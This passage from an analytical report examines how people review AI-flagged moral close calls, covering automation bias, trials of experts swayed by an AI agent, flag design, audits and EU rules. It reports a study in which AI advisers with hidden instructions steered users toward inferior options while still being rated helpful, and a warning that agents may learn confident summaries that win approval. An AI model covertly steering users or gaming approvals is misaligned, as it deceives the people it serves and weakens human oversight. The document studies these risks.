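A flag also changes which cases a reviewer sees together. Pesenti and colleagues trained three common deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer roughly a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. A doctor working through the deferred X-rays would therefore see a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than usual.

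To find out whether an unusual mix affects people's judgement, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Half the galaxies were smooth for one group, 90% for the second and 10% for the third. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They correctly identified 62% of the smooth galaxies when most were smooth, 72% when the mix was even and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. Overall, people in the two groups with uneven mixes classified about 65% of their pictures correctly, compared with 75% in the group with an even mix.

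Airport security staff tend to do the opposite, missing weapons because weapons are rare. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer several times. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. The American immigration judges who became less likely to grant asylum after granting it may have made a similar mistake.

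A queue of value-laden close calls could easily be this lopsided. Suppose a system flags a case whenever the better choice depends on whether *w*, the number of bleeds as bad as one stroke, is 1 or 3. If the drug causes 30 bleeds per 1,000 patients, the system flags patients for whom the drug prevents between 10 and 30 strokes per 1,000. A doctor who thinks *w* is 2.5 should prescribe whenever the drug prevents more than 12. If the flagged patients are spread evenly over the range, the doctor should prescribe the drug to 90% of them.

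If this doctor refuses the drug to a few patients because "yes" has come up too often, those refusals are mistakes by the doctor's own standard, although another doctor could defend each one. It is uncertain whether doctors would do this, because people sorting galaxies are not responsible for anyone, and a doctor who talks to each patient has better reasons to treat the cases separately.

### Automation bias and selective acceptance

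When a system gives advice as well as a flag, the main worry is automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. People may follow a wrong recommendation, as clinicians did in Jabbour and colleagues' study when their accuracy fell to 50%. They may also fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a pharmacist misses a dangerous drug combination that the software did not flag.

People can make either error without being lazy. Checking takes time, and it rarely finds a mistake when the machine is usually right. Departing from a recommendation can also expose people to blame, as in Albright's account of the Kentucky judges. Relying on a good machine is often sensible, and the bias is the failure to notice when it is wrong.

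*Selective acceptance* is a different problem, in which people follow advice that suits them and find fault with the rest. Suppose a judge prejudiced against one ethnic group follows every recommendation to detain its members and overrides half of the recommendations to release them. The judge's overall override rate could look unremarkable, and the prejudice would be harder to challenge because the judge would seem to be following the machine's advice.

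Expertise offers some protection against an AI's mistakes when the work can be checked. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals with varying data-science skills who used the same AI agent on the same hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, though they finished less of the test. The sample is small, but it is plausible that expertise helps, because an expert knows what a mistake looks like. That skill is less useful when both options are defensible.

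### Experts who followed a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial of how experts respond to advice on choices of this kind (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026). They recruited 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data. The analysts worked with an AI coding agent to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice service for its members.

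*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

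The analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no effect. The coin flip therefore changed an analyst's chance of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points.

Selective acceptance cannot explain much of this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But in 77% of the analysts' choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the "following" was therefore analysts accepting the first reasonable suggestion about something they had not yet considered.

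The agent also had a randomly assigned view on the final recommendation, which moved the analysts' answers by 17 points, though this could be due to chance. The agent's positions on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a system can influence a decision without recommending an answer. For example, software that flags the stroke drug and leaves the choice to the doctor still has to show the risks over either one year or ten, and classify each bleed as major or minor.

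Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When they explained those choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. This weakens one of the checks on discretion in court, because a judge who must give a reason for releasing a defendant could sincerely give one that came from the machine.

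The analysts had some grounds for trusting the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Someone whose agent keeps writing correct code may reasonably start to accept its other suggestions, but skill at coding doesn't show that the agent is right about whether each farm should count equally.

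These were choices about method, and most were not moral. The choice of how to weight farms comes closest to a value judgement. If the advice service helped small farms and did nothing for large ones, counting every farm equally would make the service look better than weighting farms by production. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) acknowledges that such decisions can depend on the "experience and values of whoever makes the call".

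People may be less willing to change their minds about moral questions than about statistical ones, and a doctor treating a patient has more at stake than an analyst working on a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts were also new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

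The agent also had instructions to take sides. An agent with no assigned position picked the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, many analysts could therefore receive the same advice, and their agreement would look like independent support for it.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. If half the doctors would prescribe the stroke drug, two doctors chosen at random would agree about half the time. If all of them followed one machine's advice as often as these analysts did, two doctors would agree 76% of the time. The hospital's agreement figures would improve because the machine's value weight had partly replaced the doctors' own.

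Influence on this scale would also remove most of the benefit of asking a person. If people choose the option favoured by a random lean 86% of the time, a simple interpretation is that they follow the lean in 72% of choices and use their own judgement in the other 28%, agreeing with the lean by chance in half of those. A perfect reviewer of the stroke drug added a benefit equal to preventing 2.4 bleeds per 1,000 patients. If that reviewer used their own judgement in only 28% of cases, and the machine's lean carried no information about the right weight, the benefit would fall to about 0.7. Ten-minute reviews would then take about 250 hours to achieve a benefit equal to preventing one bleed, instead of 70.

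### Advice on moral dilemmas

Experiments on moral advice mostly use members of the public and invented dilemmas. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used a well-known dilemma in which the only way to stop a runaway tram from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. In May 2023, they showed participants advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, some of it for sacrificing one person to save five and some against.

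The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came with reasons and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The results cover 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
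| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice strongly influenced participants' decisions. They rated advice with reasons as more plausible, but were not significantly more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable, welcome any way out, and look for a justification afterwards. If so, advice should be most tempting in close calls, because those are the choices people most want to escape.

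The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many people changed their minds or which advice moved them more. In earlier research, most people thought it wrong to push the stranger, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect. Participants also had little reason to resist the advice, since they were earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey about a hypothetical dilemma.

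Reasons did matter in a more recent experiment. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. One group answered without influence. A second first heard six actors, posing as participants, agree on an answer. The other two groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, one without reasons and the other with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the supposed AI gave answers contrary to what most people in that culture would say.

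Venerina and colleagues scored how closely people's answers matched the scripted pattern, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human actors. Giving reasons increased the AI's influence by 0.8 standard deviations, a large difference that brought it close to the actors' influence. The score does not show how many decisions changed, and the paper's explanation of its baseline is hard to follow, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

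People also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People seem to have gone along with the actors to avoid disapproval but accepted the AI's answers more sincerely. Sincere acceptance is harder to correct in a reviewer, because a secret ballot or private form would not reveal a different opinion.

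The two experiments may have found different effects of giving reasons because their participants received different amounts of advice. Krügel and colleagues' participants saw one piece of advice about one dilemma, while Venerina and colleagues' participants heard an adviser give strange answers repeatedly. When the adviser gave no reasons, some of this second group concluded that it was a "soulless machine" or needed more training. When it gave reasons for the same answers, it seemed to know a lot about ethics. A reviewer who works with a system every day is more like the second group, so explanations may do more to keep people following a bad adviser than to win their trust at first.

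Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which advice people want. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the advisers said:

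| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend |
| Shares decision only | Go to the party | Turning up helps one's reputation |
| Shares reasons only | Stay and prepare | Not overstretching oneself helps the friendship last |

When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar problem, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, because selective acceptance would predict a preference for agreement. People who are torn may want to hear the other side from someone who cares about the same things.

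The preference was modest, and it disappeared when Park and colleagues asked which adviser people would use for new tasks. Participants also became warier as the AI's role grew, rejecting all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting a message and 38% of choices about letting the AI act for them. Those who held one value much more strongly than its rival were more likely to refuse advice and drafting help. The people most willing to consult a machine may therefore be those whose values are most evenly balanced, who are also most likely to find the choice close.

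Park and colleagues did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's decision. They also inferred the "shared" decision from the questionnaire, but a person who cares most about friendship might still have wanted to skip the party. An adviser that argues from a person's own values may help them think, but it could steer them just as effectively.

People are poor at noticing when an adviser is steering them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. Those advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly five to eight times, yet 79% to 87% of people in the financial decisions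 still called them helpful. The researchers had designed one option in each decision to be the best, so an attentive user could have noticed the bad advice. In a close call, an adviser with a hidden aim could support whichever defensible option suited its developer, and a satisfaction survey would not detect the steering.

### When is following advice a mistake?

Researchers who study automation bias usually say that people rely too much on a machine if they accept its wrong recommendations, and too little if they reject its right ones. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that this definition does not work when both options are defensible. By that standard, an analyst who followed the coin flip every time made no mistakes.

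An alternative is to compare what people decide with and without advice. This measures influence, as Anthropic's trial did, but influence can be good. A doctor who changes their mind because a colleague points out that the patient lives alone, and could not call for help after a stroke, has made a better decision.

It is more useful to ask whether people respond to the quality of the advice. Someone who would have followed the opposite advice just as readily is not responding to its quality. Krügel and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern, since bare instructions worked as well as instructions with reasons. The analysts are harder to judge because the agent gave them an honest argument for a defensible option, and it is reasonable to be moved by a good argument. If they made a mistake, it was to stop after hearing one side.

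One way to detect erratic advice is to check whether swapping two decisions would help under every reasonable value weight. But if a machine always uses *w* = 1.5, a doctor who follows it will pass this test perfectly, even if the doctor or the patient would have chosen a very different weight.

When a patient makes the decision, it can be judged against the patient's own values, but even that standard is unreliable if the machine also helped the patient work out how bad a stroke would be. Asking patients what they think before they see any advice would give a cleaner comparison.

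Even when the advice is good, many philosophers are troubled by *moral deference*, which means accepting a moral view on someone else's authority. Few people would object to a patient who believes a mole is cancerous because a doctor said so, but it seems stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a well-informed friend said so. Someone who defers in this way may do the right thing without understanding why, and so may not know what to do in a slightly different case. A judge who deferred could not properly explain a sentence to the defendant, which is part of what Susienka thinks the defendant deserves.

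However, moral decisions affect people who care more about the result than about the decision maker's understanding. If an adviser knew better how to weigh a defendant's liberty against public safety, a judge who ignored the advice in order to think independently would be putting their own moral development ahead of defendants' interests. People also defer sensibly in ordinary life, as when someone furious with a colleague asks a calmer friend whether an email is fair and trusts the answer.

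This defence requires reason to think that the adviser is more reliable, which is hard to establish for close calls. If the options are on a par, neither is better, so the adviser can't be more reliable about which one is. Even if there is a correct weight for the values involved, past outcomes can't show that the machine uses it. A machine's lean could still deserve deference if it came from an authoritative source, such as a public inquiry that had agreed on a figure for all hospitals, because the doctor would then be deferring to the inquiry. Kentucky judges who followed their legislature's recommendation may have had a reason of this kind, but the analysts who followed a coin flip did not.

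Who holds the authority to decide also matters. Patients may take advice about their own treatment from anyone, including a chatbot, and give it as much weight as they like. A judge has less freedom, because the law gives the decision to the judge and not to the company that trained the system. If the judge adopts the system's leaning without noticing, the company's weighting of values determines whether the defendant is released, even though the court record names the judge as the decision maker.

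## How should the flag and the review be designed?

The designer of a flag must choose its wording, what to show beside it and who will answer it. No study has compared designs on value-laden close calls, so the evidence comes from related problems, and some of the choices are supported only by argument.

### What should the flag tell the reviewer?

A flag could read "the model is uncertain", or it could name the trade-off, as in "this depends on how you weigh strokes against bleeds". For the stroke drug, whose effects are well measured, a message about uncertainty would only prompt clinicians to order tests that cannot settle the choice. Clinicians who saw the message "The model defers to you", which gives no reason, missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. Nobody has tested whether naming the trade-off would have helped. But guideline labels such as "2B" and "weak" confused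 many of their readers, which is a reason to name the trade-off in plain words.

If the drug might prevent anywhere from 5 to 60 strokes, the flag should report both the missing facts and the value question. The facts should come first, because a better estimate may remove the need to answer the value question.

It is harder to decide whether to add a recommendation. Most clinicians want one, even a weak one. But a recommendation on a close call reflects how the designer weighed the values involved, and the analysts who followed a coin flip adopted someone else's choices without noticing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that systems could offer alternatives instead of one proposal to accept or reject. Showing the case for each option fits close calls well, but a language model that writes both cases could easily make one more persuasive.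 Fixed wording that doctors and patients have agreed on in advance would be safer than new arguments written for each patient.

*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding case by case whether to show people extra information, such as a prediction. The method estimates people's error rate on similar cases with and without the information. If people are wrong 30% of the time without a prediction and 24% with it, showing it lowers the error rate by 6 percentage points. If they are wrong 36% of the time with it, the system should hide it. On benchmark datasets, this method did better than always or never showing the information.

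The method requires right answers, so it does not transfer directly to the stroke drug. A hospital could instead measure how often the decision matches a value weight that the patient stated beforehand. The user studies also suggest that people follow a prediction more when they have asked for it than when it appears automatically, so an optional "show recommendation" button may influence people more than it appears to.

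For the stroke drug, a flag could look like this, with invented baseline risks:

Suppose a doctor and a patient are deciding on a drug that lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of major bleeding. The flag could state that the choice depends on what the patient values, because the risks for this patient are well known and more tests are unlikely to change them. It could then list the expected outcomes for 1,000 similar patients over five years, which are 60 strokes without the drug and 40 with it, and 20 major bleeds without the drug and 50 with it. The doctor would explain what a stroke and a major bleed would each mean for daily life, ask which the patient would find worse and by how much, and record the answer before continuing. If the patient cannot answer, the doctor would ask someone close to them what they would have wanted. Only after the answer is recorded would the flag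 show that the drug fits the values of a patient who thinks one stroke is worse than 1.5 major bleeds, and that going without it fits the values of a patient who thinks a stroke is less bad than that.

The flag gives totals for both options so that neither appears only as a gain or only as a loss. It holds back the figure of 1.5 because a patient who saw it first might anchor on it and answer "about 2". The software should also randomize which option comes first and record the order, so the hospital can check whether it influences decisions.

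Few patients can give a precise ratio, so a good decision aid would ask several easier questions. A flag for a bail judge would need a different final step, since there is no patient to ask. It should show any weight the legislature has set and require the judge to write down a reason.

### Should the reviewer commit to a view first?

A randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 gives some reason to doubt a popular safeguard against automation bias, which is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Without prompting, just 12.5% of them mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When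 the researchers put the question to them directly, the figure was still only 37.5%.

Requiring one group to form a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The study was small and tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture in the final block, so the physicians' first impressions may have been poor. The result is weak evidence that committing first does harm, and it does not support the idea that committing first protects people.

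The analysts in Anthropic's trial point the same way, since they often switched even after taking a side.

A better reason to record a first view on close calls is that it lets a hospital measure the system's influence. Suppose doctors record which way they lean on 200 flagged cases, then read the arguments for each option and change their minds on 60. If 50 of those 60 changes are towards the option at the top of the screen, the layout is determining some of the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also value the record as an audit trail, though they warn that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

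When a decision is the patient's own, the patient's view is the one worth recording. A doctor can ask the patient how bad a stroke or a bleed would be before giving the probabilities, when neither of them knows which option the answer will favour.

### One reviewer, a panel or the person affected?

A competent patient should decide about their own treatment, and trials of decision aids are good evidence that patients can do so with help. When a decision affects several people, an organisation might prefer a panel to a single official. There is no direct evidence on panels for flagged close calls, but the kidney surveys can be used to estimate roughly how much a panel would help.

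The table shows how often a second reviewer, or a second panel of the same size, would give the kidney to a different patient, for two of the controversial pairs of patients. It assumes that panel members vote independently and the majority decides.

| Share of people who favour patient A | One reviewer | Panel of three | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 72% | 40% | 31% | 14% |

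A panel makes decisions more predictable when most people lean the same way. When opinion is evenly divided, a panel of nine is barely more predictable than one person, because the result still depends on who is on the panel. Deciding those cases consistently requires a rule.

Discussion could improve on a simple vote by bringing out a fact that one member had missed. But members may also go along with each other, as people did with the actors in the Russian experiment. Panel members should therefore write down their views before they talk.

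Requiring two reviewers to agree works best when there is a fact to check. When two trained people independently identify the same face, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but two judges who agree to release a borderline defendant may simply have similar values. Reviewers would also often disagree on close calls, so the organisation would need a way to break ties.

### How many cases should a reviewer receive?

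*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases it has already sent to a person and uses that count when deciding whether to send another. By contrast, designers usually choose a threshold for flagging as if the tenth case of the day received the same attention as the first.

In one simulation, a person improves during a short warm-up and then tires. Under one setting, with a session of 100 cases, the person starts at 80% accuracy and peaks at about 95% after two or three cases. Accuracy then falls to 92% after 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. The system learns to send difficult cases while the person is fresh and to handle more itself later. It was more accurate than earlier methods that sent people the same share of cases. However, the fatigue was simulated, and the tasks had right answers.

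On a close call, that policy could be unfair. A patient seen at 9 a.m. would choose whether to take the drug, while one seen at 4 p.m. would get the machine's choice because the doctor was tired. Most decisions about long-term treatment can wait a day, so the hospital should postpone the conversation or find another doctor. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, task rotation and shared shifts for similar reasons.

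*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that defers fewer questions to experts when they have a backlog. It defers a question when the expected loss from the machine's answer is greater than the total loss from asking an expert, including the extra wait for everyone else in the queue. If a wrong answer is a loss of 10 and asking is a loss of 2, the system defers whenever the machine is less than 80% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the loss from asking to 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The paper assumes that the experts are always correct, which makes no sense for a choice between two defensible options.

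The idea still applies if the designer replaces the expected loss from a wrong answer with the expected benefit of a review. When the queue is long, the system should first drop the choices with the least at stake, such as the drug that prevents 2 strokes and causes 3 bleeds. It should not shorten the queue by narrowing the permissible weights, because how busy the clinic is doesn't affect whether a patient's view of strokes is reasonable.

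A recurring tie may need a written rule, for the same reasons of fairness and economy that favour settling value weights in advance. No study shows how many repeats should trigger a rule, but a log of flags could help an organisation decide. If officials cite the same considerations each time and still decide differently, they are disagreeing about weights, and a public body could settle them. If officials keep citing a fact that the form leaves out, such as who would look after a defendant's children, the organisation should collect that fact before it writes the rule.

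The time involved can also guide the decision. An agency that spends ten minutes on each of 600 similar cases a year uses 100 hours a year. If the rule removed the need for those reviews, a 300-hour inquiry would have saved as much time as it took within three years. This reasoning applies only to officials' decisions, not to a patient's choice about the stroke drug.

### Auditing the reviewers

An organisation that uses disguised repeat cases to check whether reviewers answer consistently should wait a few weeks before repeating each case, and the second answer must not affect the real person. It should choose the disguise carefully, since changing a patient's job from pianist to accountant could change how much numb fingers matter.

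Small audits are imprecise. If a reviewer changes their answer on 10 of 50 repeated cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%. With 40 changes in 200 cases, the range narrows to between 14% and 26%. Few reviewers will see 200 repeats, so organisations should pool the results and use them to judge the process. A high rate of change on one kind of case is a good reason to consider a rule for it.

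Neely suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as do Mitchell and colleagues. A true close call has no known answer, but an auditor can plant a case that only looks like one. For example, the auditor could flag a test case in which the drug prevents 40 strokes and causes 5 bleeds. A reviewer who withholds the drug with no sign that the patient objects to it has probably stopped reading the numbers. Mitchell and colleagues would give reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or retraining.

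They also propose watching whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They accept that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a doctor who knows that the hospital times each review can leave the screen open without reading it.

To look for prejudice, an auditor should compare real decisions about flagged people with similar risks, and also use test cases that differ only in ethnicity. If judges release 55 of 100 borderline defendants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, chance could easily explain the gap. With 400 in each group and the same rates, the gap would be much harder to attribute to chance. The comparison has to cover the whole court, because in Kentucky most of the racial gap came from differences between judges. It should also cover who gets flagged, since a system that sends one group's cases to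 review more often makes that group wait longer.

### What do the rules require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 2026), these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

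None of this depends on whether a particular choice is morally close. A system is high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to, and the same duty covers every case it handles. A company could comply without identifying any close calls, and flagging them is not enough to comply. The article requires two human checks only for remote biometric identification, where a person can confirm a fact, and EU or national law can waive that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

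The duties are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Software that advises on the stroke drug would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

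Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. EDRi (2026), a digital rights network, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Whether it covers a decision also depends on the decision's effect and the absence of a human, regardless of how closely the values are balanced. An insurer that sent only close calls to its staff would still need an exception for every clear refusal that its software issued alone.

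The European Commission has proposed changing the article, but the amendments are still pending. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October 2026, and Rudl expects the European Parliament's position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

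The trigger in Kentucky's 2011 bail law also did not depend on how evenly balanced the moral considerations were, because the law's recommendation was based only on the defendant's risk score.

AI developers have their own conventions about when a system should consult its user. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that ask for approval as they work, and say that Anthropic emphasises giving instructions at the start of a task and having the agent return to the user when it needs to. A user could say at the start how to weigh competing values, for example how much privacy to give up for convenience. Otherwise the agent has to recognise a value conflict before it can ask about it, and language models have been unreliable at recognising such conflicts.

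### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, one of the researchers who found that seeing a risk score can change how people weigh risk, argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that laws require for government algorithms, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. A close-call flag could be used in the same way. A bail agency might point to the 5% of cases it sends to judges as proof that people make the moral decisions, when the real dispute is about the cut-off it applies to the other 95%.

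One reply is to demand evidence that the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper that says meaningful oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A checklist could confirm that a doctor has ten minutes per flag, but finding out whether that time changes any decisions would require an experiment.

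Green's point about ability also depends on what the reviewer has to do. It is strongest when a person must catch a machine's mistakes, as the physicians with the heart sounds failed to do. A patient who says how much they dread a stroke doesn't need to find an error, because they are supplying information the machine lacks. The criticism still largely applies to a judge, who has no such special knowledge of the right weight. The point about legitimacy also largely holds, and an agency can answer it only by opening the cut-off and the permitted weights to public challenge.

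Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Agents produce long plans and records faster than people can read them. Users get tired of approving each step and start to approve without looking, and they lose practice at doing the task themselves. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to accept. A flagging system could deteriorate similarly. If its developer treated every flag that a busy doctor dismissed as a false alarm, the system would learn to stop flagging cases.

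They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. These would help, they say, but a tired person may not read them. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They doubt this, partly because a system that serves many users has to deal with their conflicting needs.

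The evidence from Mitchell and colleagues is uneven. Some of it comes from developers' own accounts of supervising coding agents, and the cited study of brain activity involved people writing essays. A close-call flag is also quite different from the constant approvals they describe, because the doctor answers one specific question. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. Their warning applies fully if flags become so frequent that doctors answer them by habit.

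Fast-moving agents are a harder case. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people may be unable to supervise agents working at superhuman speed, and that oversight is costly even when possible. An agent that makes thousands of small trade-offs an hour cannot stop for each one. Its user would have to decide at the start how to weigh competing values, and reserve flags for choices that are both close and hard to reverse.

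A hospital could also stop asking doctors to check every prediction. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price to test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, then have experts audit random samples of its work. Audits would suit the estimate of 20 strokes and 30 bleeds, because an auditor can compare it with what happened to past patients. They would work much less well for the choice between risking a stroke and risking a bleed, because an auditor might not learn that a patient had wanted the other option until after the stroke or bleed.
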